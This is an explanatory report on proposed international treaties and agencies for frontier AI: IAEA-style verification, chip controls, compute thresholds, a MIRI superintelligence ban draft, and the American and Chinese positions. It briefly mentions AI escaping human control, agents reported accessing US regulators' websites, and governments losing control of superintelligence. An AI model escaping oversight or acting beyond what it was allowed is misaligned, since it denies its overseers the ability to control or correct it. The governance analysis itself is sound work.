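Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued from nuclear history that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and what it consists of. Everyone knew after Hiroshima what an atomic bomb could do, but nobody had established how AI might destroy the world. Afina and Lewis made the same objection that month and worried that talk of extinction was distracting from harm AI was already doing to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

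Belfield answered in 2024 that the leading states already agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing would supply the missing evidence. He was partly right, since Trump and Xi have endorsed minimum guardrails. But they have not defined those guardrails, and the United States opposes the UN Panel that was supposed to establish the facts.

Brundage thinks governments could at least agree on a few minimum standards, because hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easy to produce. An agency could then check whether everyone with a very large amount of compute meets them. This seems realistic, although he admits such rules might cover only the most extreme risks.

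Agreement on the danger was not enough to bring nuclear weapons under international control either. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946, a year after the destruction of Hiroshima. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On this view, Washington and Beijing would need to see a shared interest in restraint as well as a shared danger. A serious accident might persuade them. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis led rivals to cooperate fairly quickly, but waiting for an AI equivalent is a considerable risk.

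### What governments would get in return

Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspection partly because they wanted reactors, training and fuel. Belfield wants an AI agency to have the same two jobs as the IAEA, promoting the technology and checking how countries use it. Under this proposal, only countries that accepted the agency's checks could import advanced chips.

Horowitz and Kahn object that an arrangement like this is an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can supply. Restrictions also encourage buyers to develop substitutes. If free, open models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses and armies, fewer countries will need the restricted chips. The objection grows stronger as models become more efficient. But for now, many governments want more chips than they can get, and a country that hoped to train its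 own frontier model would have few other suppliers.

Another problem with trading chips for inspection, as with the nuclear bargain, is that countries may later misuse the technology they receive. Harack and colleagues think an agreement to share chips can work only if the supplier is willing to accept that risk. Better monitoring could reduce the risk and also benefit the supplier. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used American chips, it might replace some blanket bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more.

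The bargain fits the two most important countries badly. An AI treaty built like the Non-Proliferation Treaty would inspect Brazil and Indonesia while exempting the United States and China, the source of most of the danger. The United States already has the chips. China would value access to them, but it is also building its own chip industry so that it does not depend on American permission.

Each of them could offer the other reassurance. Brundage hopes that checks on minimum standards would ease the pressure on developers, because none would have to abandon all caution for fear that a rival already had. That resembles American and Soviet arms control more than the IAEA. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side accepted the other's inspectors in order to send its own. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways to verify missiles late in the Cold War helped make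 that treaty possible.

### Who would enforce the rules

The IAEA can report violations but cannot punish them. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) finds the same weakness in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, even though it can send inspectors at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's rights over its use of chemical weapons, but Russia protected its ally from stronger measures in the UN Security Council. Wasil concludes that enforcement depends on the great powers, which is discouraging for AI because they are also the most likely violators.

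Brundage, who supports the IAEA model, reaches a similar conclusion from Iran. Hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings about Iran's uranium, but Iran was bombed anyway. Governments also disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and inspectors could not settle that by measuring material. He expects the same "last mile" problem in AI. An agency might keep track of the ten largest data centres fairly easily and still not know whether a company had turned off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

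Other countries might also have too little time to respond to a violation. Negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal wanted Iran to need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, so that others could act first. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds. Training takes longer, depending on the size of the data centre and of the training run. If a government expelled inspectors from a data centre with 1.5 million chips, it could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in about two days. A run a hundred times larger would take more than six months, which leaves time for threats and negotiation. An agency would therefore be much more likely to stop a government from getting far ahead than to stop it from reproducing what others had already done.

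Chips offer one means of enforcement that uranium does not. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that would work only with a valid licence. If the owner broke the rules, the licensing body could refuse to renew it without waiting for the Security Council. But a government that relied on these chips would be giving others the power to shut down part of its economy. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. The United States and China would probably each demand a veto, and either could then block enforcement, as they already can in the Security Council.

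Another proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" by Hendrycks and colleagues, would not need an agency. As Hatz describes it, rivals would deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage the data centres involved. This would be quick and need nobody's consent, but it could start a war if one side mistook an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance. That risk makes reliable inspection more valuable.

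### Private companies and armed forces

Governments ran the early nuclear programmes themselves, whereas private companies build nearly all frontier AI. A government that signed a treaty would first need laws requiring its companies to admit inspectors, and the companies would have reason to resist. Baker and colleagues cite reports that some leading developers had failed to keep safety commitments or had suppressed whistleblowers. They also describe lobbyists telling the US Congress that strict rules would let China take the lead from the United States.

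Private ownership could make some violations easier to find, because companies have investors, suppliers and electricity bills, and their employees often leave for competitors. Belfield estimates that a regime for frontier AI would have to deal with only five to ten of the biggest companies. Barnett adds that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might have trouble hiding it. AI companies worried about their secrets might accept inspectors who could visit only agreed places, as West Germany and Japan did. But those inspectors could miss hidden work, as the IAEA did in Iraq.

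Military use is harder to deal with. The IAEA never had to inspect the American or Soviet arsenals, because its job was to keep civilian material out of weapons. With AI, the same data centre may serve a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day. Barnett expects governments to be reluctant to let anyone count the chips at sensitive military sites, and warns that some may stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect. A treaty that exempted military data centres would let a government move a forbidden training run into one, but military leaders would probably oppose a treaty that included them.

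Harack and colleagues suggest that governments should keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment, so that later inspections would reveal less about that equipment. They also want research on movable data centres that inspectors could examine before an army took them to an undisclosed location. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in the weapons themselves, which they expect to remain difficult even after five years of work.

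Horowitz and Kahn raise a deeper objection about military value. Even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's military position, so a treaty can set a clear limit. AI is more like engines or electricity, because each improvement is worth something and no single one changes everything. Negotiators would therefore have trouble deciding where restraint should begin. However, a country that cheated a little would also gain only a little, and its rivals would have time to respond. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead. The IAEA model would then have a clear limit to enforce, but countries would be enormously tempted to break it.

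### What AI could borrow from the IAEA

The IAEA's way of reaching conclusions may be more useful for AI than its powers. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's annual conference, Krawec (2026) examined whether each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states could work for AI. She judged them by technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political support and how soon they could be used. She took no position on whether there should be an IAEA for AI.

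The IAEA uses three kinds of information: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, satellite images and tips from other governments. Analysts compare the three roughly once a year for each country, which makes a false statement in any one of them hard to maintain.

Analysts might check a data centre's declared number of chips against its electricity use. If a company declares 100,000 chips, and each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site should draw around 140 megawatts. If the electricity company's records show 210 megawatts, there is enough extra power for another 50,000 chips. There may be an innocent explanation, such as older equipment or a second tenant. Analysts would check customs records and the company's announcements, then ask for an explanation or a visit. These steps would not require access to the company's models.

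Krawec recommends starting with open sources. IAEA software collects news reports, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear activity twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item for the countries they cover. She thinks an independent research group could build a public version for AI, covering chip shipments, new models and patents, without permission from any government or company. She rates voluntary reports by developers as moderately feasible, because companies already publish some safety information and might offer more to avoid stricter laws. She gives full lists of the hardware in each data centre a low feasibility rating, because obtaining them would require an international body with the power to demand them.

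That last rating may be too pessimistic for the United States and China. They could exchange confidential lists directly, as nuclear rivals have done with missiles, without first creating an agency. An open database would miss the most important cases, because a government hiding a training run would not announce it. It would be more useful for showing which official statements deserve a closer look.

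The IAEA also began with a small task and took several decades to gain broader powers. An AI body could start by counting chips in a few data centres whose owners volunteer, which would let engineers test the monitoring equipment before any treaty depended on it. Barnett would object that AI is advancing too quickly to spend decades on this, and at the tenfold rate he is probably right. He thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, so a registry that starts later will have more old chips to find.

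For some countries, the IAEA draws conclusions only about declared nuclear material, and an AI body could do the same for chips. It could report that a country's declared chips were where they should be and had done the work their owners described, without claiming that the country had no undeclared chips.

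## Treaties and agencies proposed for frontier AI, and how governments have answered

An agency that only counted declared chips would give governments a lot of information about AI developers but would not stop any of them. Since 2023, researchers have drafted much stronger arrangements, up to a worldwide ban on training new frontier models.

### Four institutions and a joint laboratory

Of the proposals, the four bodies that Ho and colleagues sketched in 2023 would restrain developers least. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the UN Panel now does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems for countries that commercial developers serve badly, much as Gavi, an international vaccine partnership, negotiates bulk contracts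 for low-income countries. An AI Safety Project would be a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that European governments run together.

The laboratory would have its own engineers and a large supply of compute, and leading developers would let its staff work on their models. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it and hoped membership would widen later. It would publish its safety findings, while members could share ownership of anything with commercial value. Members would share the cost, so none would have to wait for another to pay for a safety method that everyone could use.

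Developers might refuse to take part in the proposed safety laboratory. Researchers who can study a model closely may also be able to copy it or work out how to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues suggested restricting membership and giving each team only the access it needs. A team that designs tests can send questions to a model over the internet. A team that studies a model's internal workings needs the weights, but could often use an older model. The laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence a system during development. Ho and colleagues proposed joint appointments to reduce that loss, but were not sure that a separate laboratory was the best way to do the research.

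Ho and colleagues hoped that the Collaborative could use its models to repair security flaws in power grids and other essential systems before attackers found them. But a model good enough to do that would also be useful to attackers who stole it.

### A pause when testers find too much risk

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and adds its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. National AI institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it when necessary. A developer above the threshold would have to let public testers examine its model at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings as well as its answers. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure the developer paused.

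Accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would check who their customers were and report how much compute each one used. An international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between governments, but each government would enforce the rules at home. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models and would need both the United States and China. Unlike several rival proposals, it would not exempt an international laboratory from its limits.

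These proposals depend on judging whether a model is dangerous, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The UK institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, says the tests may not prove danger either. A model that fails a biology test probably cannot help a novice make a weapon, but one that passes may still not be much help in a laboratory. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether novices can make a biological weapon with a model's help.

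Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil have drafted a stricter treaty that would make developers provide positive evidence that their models are safe. The science is so uncertain that institutes will rarely stop a model if they have to prove it is dangerous, and few developers could start one if they have to prove it is safe. The burden of proof may therefore matter more than the compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues are ambiguous about who should bear it. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does.

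The treaty would also need a rule for disagreements between institutes. Developers and governments may give the deepest access only to the institute in their own country, so American and Chinese officials would each judge their own country's models. Foreign regulators similarly relied on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, so an institute there could hardly halt a project the leadership wanted.

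Governments could introduce security audits, customer checks by cloud companies and incident reporting without waiting for a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues consider incident reporting crucial because the public and politicians may act only on evidence of actual harm.

### Domestic rules, an agency, chip controls and an allied project

Belfield would use the supply of chips to enforce a similar system. His proposal, written in 2024 and published in 2025, has four parts. Governments would first regulate their own developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company would initially have to notify its government of a large training run, and later it might need permission to start the run and to release the model.

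An International AI Agency would then align these national rules. Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries, whereas Belfield's agency would check companies and data centres directly. It would begin with remote monitoring and might later send inspectors to examine randomly chosen chips for tampering. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell advanced chips only to countries that the agency found compliant.

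A country that broke the rules would keep the chips it already had. Belfield thinks losing access to new ones would still hurt, because a developer with outdated chips soon falls behind its competitors.

In the last part of the package, the United States, its allies and private companies would build frontier models together. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and allies support with money and resources. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, at a total cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, which few companies could afford alone.

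Belfield ranked the partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He put it first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. One of the five is being the least adversarial, but that ranking is generous because the partnership excludes China. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, because of the military value of frontier AI and the risk of espionage. He also expects the inspection agency to consist of American allies and leaves agreements with adversaries until the final phase of the partnership.

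Belfield admits that chip controls encourage smuggling and the development of rival supply chains, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the conditions. He also admits that China might see the package as hostile, but replies that the existing export controls offer it no way to regain access, whereas his agreement would.

The first step has already run into trouble. Belfield wanted to build on American rules from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The national institutes have tested models together, as Belfield hoped, but governments have not turned that work into common legal requirements.

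### One developer for the whole world

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that a single institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), should develop the most advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Governments would jointly support MAGIC, share the benefits and forbid anyone else to do the same work. With only one developer, there would be no commercial or national race, and MAGIC's staff could spend as long on safety as its members allowed.

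According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil would limit everyone outside the consortium to 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil's separate draft treaty would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, and its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review that threshold. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million and one of 10²¹ FLOP about $1,400. The lower threshold would cover many students and small companies.

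Under a rival plan by Tolga Bilge, only an international Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models using more than 10²³ FLOP, and even the laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The MAGIC proposal describes its goal more than how to reach it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis left open how to persuade governments to accept the ban on other developers and what laws would enforce it.

### A ban on the next frontier models

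The strictest of these designs, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would bar even an international laboratory from training a new frontier model. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, believe that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They note that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%.

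Under one proposed treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. They would try to bring in nearly every country. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both free to download in 2025, each used about four or five times as much training compute as the upper limit allows. People could still use existing models, but developers could not train successors on that scale.

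Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a secret run at the upper limit would take

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. The same chips could reach the lower limit in 18 days, so small secret runs would remain possible.

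That protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the 16 chips could match the banned run in a little over two months. If the compute needed fell by a factor of ten each year, they would need less than two days.

For this reason, the agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes practical. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used no new methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had broken the ban. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

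Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the project if necessary. They would also have to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against countries outside the agreement. The ban could last for decades. Members might lift it once researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in controlling AI and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse.

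Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A slow start is risky because developers may train a model that could cause a catastrophe, or do much of the work of AI research, before a ban takes effect. Governments would then have to ban further training and also control how people use that model, which would take more intrusive checks.

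| Proposal | Members | Threshold | Who inspects | What follows a breach | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety laboratory | Risk-conscious governments, companies and civil society groups | None | Nobody | No rules to break | Agreements with developers on access to models |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Must include the United States and China | National institutes decide | Institutes and private auditors, perhaps an international body | National enforcement; a finding of unacceptable risk requires a pause | Security audits, customer checks and incident reports |
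| Belfield's package | The United States and its allies, probably without China | 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | National regulators, then an international agency | Loss of new advanced chips | Domestic rules and model testing |
| MAGIC | States that sign | 10²⁴ FLOP in related proposals | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| MIRI draft | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; monitoring from 10²² | Inspectors, with national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then disruption | Transparency and confidence-building |

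### Who would hold the power

MAGIC would put the world's most powerful AI in one institution. Anyone who captured that institution, by manipulating its voting rules or by force, would have no competitor. The MIRI draft avoids that danger because nobody would have the new models, but it would give the United States and China great power over other countries. The two countries could change the thresholds, and a country that stayed out could not own large numbers of advanced chips. India, which rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, would have at least as much reason to object to the MIRI draft.

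A government could also use the monitoring of researchers against its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They suggest limits on the inspectors' powers, transparency and joint control by several governments. Their comparison is weaker if superintelligence is many decades away, because the world would live with the surveillance long before the danger was near.

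### What the world would give up

An essay in Lawfare calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because advanced AI will speed up science, cure diseases and create great wealth. A ban would delay these benefits, and it would most harm people who died of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Scher and colleagues reply that existing models and narrow research tools would stay available. That would only reduce the loss, since scientists may most need new general-purpose models.

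The choice depends on how large the danger is and how much a delay would reduce it. If the chance of human extinction is 10% and a ten-year ban would halve it, the ban lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% would expect the same ban to lower it by only 0.05 points, and might well prefer to have new medicines sooner. In either case, a delay would achieve very little if researchers didn't use the time to find a better way of controlling AI.

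The Lawfare essay instead proposes that the United States and China cooperate on developing AI. An AI model is only code, so the United States could give China a copy at almost no cost and still have its own. This might reduce the incentive to race, because the loser would get the winner's model anyway. But a shared model that was hard to control would be dangerous in both countries, and each government would suspect the other of keeping a better one. Ho and colleagues say that sharing powerful systems widely could also spread dangerous technology.

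### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another country would reach the same point in a couple of years. A treaty between the two would therefore gain some time but could not last for decades without everyone else.

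Belfield's proposal relies on chip sales to bring in other countries, but this would have less effect on China because it is developing its own chips. Ho and colleagues warn that a club of friendly governments can agree faster but may find it harder to recruit others later, because newcomers would have little say in rules the club had already written.

The MIRI draft's response to outsiders is stronger but also more dangerous. "Disruption" could mean a cyberattack or an air strike, and a country with nuclear weapons might retaliate. A strike can also leave inspectors knowing less, as the attacks on Iran did. Chips are small and widely traded, so they would be at least as hard to trace afterwards as uranium.

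### Agreeing too early

A treaty that fixed today's rules could protect the wrong technology or the wrong institutions. Compute might become a poor measure of danger if a new kind of AI needed much less of it. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not withstand such a change, which is another reason they want to restrict research.

Most drafters expect to revise their thresholds but disagree about how often. Miotti and Wasil's treaty requires a review at least once a year, while the AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler have suggested reviews as often as every couple of months. Frequent revisions would keep the rules current but would give governments more opportunities to weaken them.

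José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer a framework convention, in which governments accept general duties first and add detailed protocols later. To keep it from staying vague, they would list the protocols at the start and set a timetable for negotiating them. Other researchers think any treaty is unrealistic for now and would instead strengthen existing summits, standards bodies and national institutes. This approach keeps governments flexible, but it leaves developers free to continue their work and gives states more time to build secret sites.

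### The American answer

The United States has rejected international authority over AI but accepted a few narrower arrangements. At the Security Council's first meeting on the risks of frontier AI, on 23 September 2026, the United States said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Council a year earlier that the United States totally rejected centralised international control of AI. This position rules out most of the designs in the table, but not necessarily a joint laboratory or a partnership with allies.

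The administration mostly relies on voluntary commitments from American companies. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the document that industry leaders signed at a White House lunch on 29 September. The document recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' boards. The signatories called it "morally binding", but no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. OpenAI had recently confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator.

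The US government has been willing to use some coercion. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models. It also agreed to an incident channel with China in September. It seems to object mainly to letting an international body decide when American companies must stop.

Some American analysts object to any limit that they think would help China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank where Dodge works, describes AI as a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It also argues that China is behind in foundation models and advanced hardware and would gain if others slowed down while it tried to speed up.

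Counting chips partly answers the first objection, because it limits something developers need without requiring anyone to classify every use of AI as civilian or military. The second objection depends on China being able to speed up under the agreement, which good verification would make harder. But Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would give up the American lead, so the United States would lose something its leaders value highly even with perfect compliance.

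Law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about American interests, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. They then propose a plan for governing it in Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026).

The prospect of a lasting lead would still tempt either government to cheat. But a government that expected to lose control of its own superintelligence would gain nothing by winning the race, so it could safely stop if it trusted its rival to see the danger the same way.

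### What China has offered

China officially supports a global institution but opposes the kind of chip restrictions that several proposals rely on. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government backed discussions within the UN about an international body to govern AI. It also called for AI to remain under human control and for governments to test systems according to their risk. It opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold back other countries, a position that would be hard to reconcile with Belfield's proposed agreement among American allies.

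China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, again gives the UN a central place and emphasises help for developing countries. China does not offer in either text to cap Chinese training runs or admit foreign inspectors. The World AI Cooperation Organization, China's main institutional project, does not require its members to do either.

China gives up little by supporting the UN while the United States is blocking a strong agency there. It would not have to decide whether to accept inspections unless Washington changed its mind. The bilateral talks could reveal more about both governments' intentions, but Asia Society warns that competition over chips and military uses leaves them vulnerable to disputes about access and verification.

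### France and the coalitions

France has gone further than the United States in considering binding rules. In 2024, according to Belfield, its national AI commission recommended a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and how they are audited. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission and led preparations for the 2025 Paris summit, wanted to launch the organization there, along with a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest.

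A public-interest AI foundation began at the summit with $400 million, but governments did not create the agency. China, France and dozens of other countries signed a declaration in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. The declaration set no binding limits, and the United States and the UK refused to sign it.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments promised to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate precautions, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds.

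The Group of Seven, a group of large industrial democracies, has had more success with voluntary rules. In October 2023 it adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a system for companies to report how they follow it. The code can spread good practice among companies that want to improve, but it gives the group no way to stop a company that doesn't, and it covers Chinese developers only if they volunteer.

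In September 2025, Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN Panel, announced at the UN a call by more than 200 prominent people for an international agreement on "red lines", meaning things that AI must never do or be used for. They set a deadline of the end of 2026. The understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions covers one possible red line, but it falls well short of the enforceable agreement the campaigners wanted.

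### The UN's year

Guterres's request in Bridgetown in November 2026 left governments free to choose the legal form of a multilateral framework. A year is probably too short for a detailed treaty. The Council of Europe needed about two years to negotiate its AI convention, even though its members mostly agreed on the principles. The UN could produce a political declaration much sooner, or a short framework convention that left thresholds and inspections for later.

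The General Assembly can adopt a declaration without American support, as it did when it appointed the UN Panel, but it cannot make the United States accept a treaty. A framework without the United States, which has most of the world's largest AI clusters, would do little to restrain frontier developers, though other governments could use it to align their laws.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that fast progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments agreed quickly to share information after Chernobyl, which supports this. But a crisis could make an inspection treaty less likely if each side suspected the other of an attack, so negotiators would benefit from drafting a text beforehand.

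Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework for most of the year he asked for. Candidates to succeed him had good reason to avoid promising a powerful AI agency, because any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a nominee. Rafael Grossi, Argentina's nominee, favours minimum guarantees from the leading companies. The United States could accept such guarantees more easily than an agency with the power to stop a training run.
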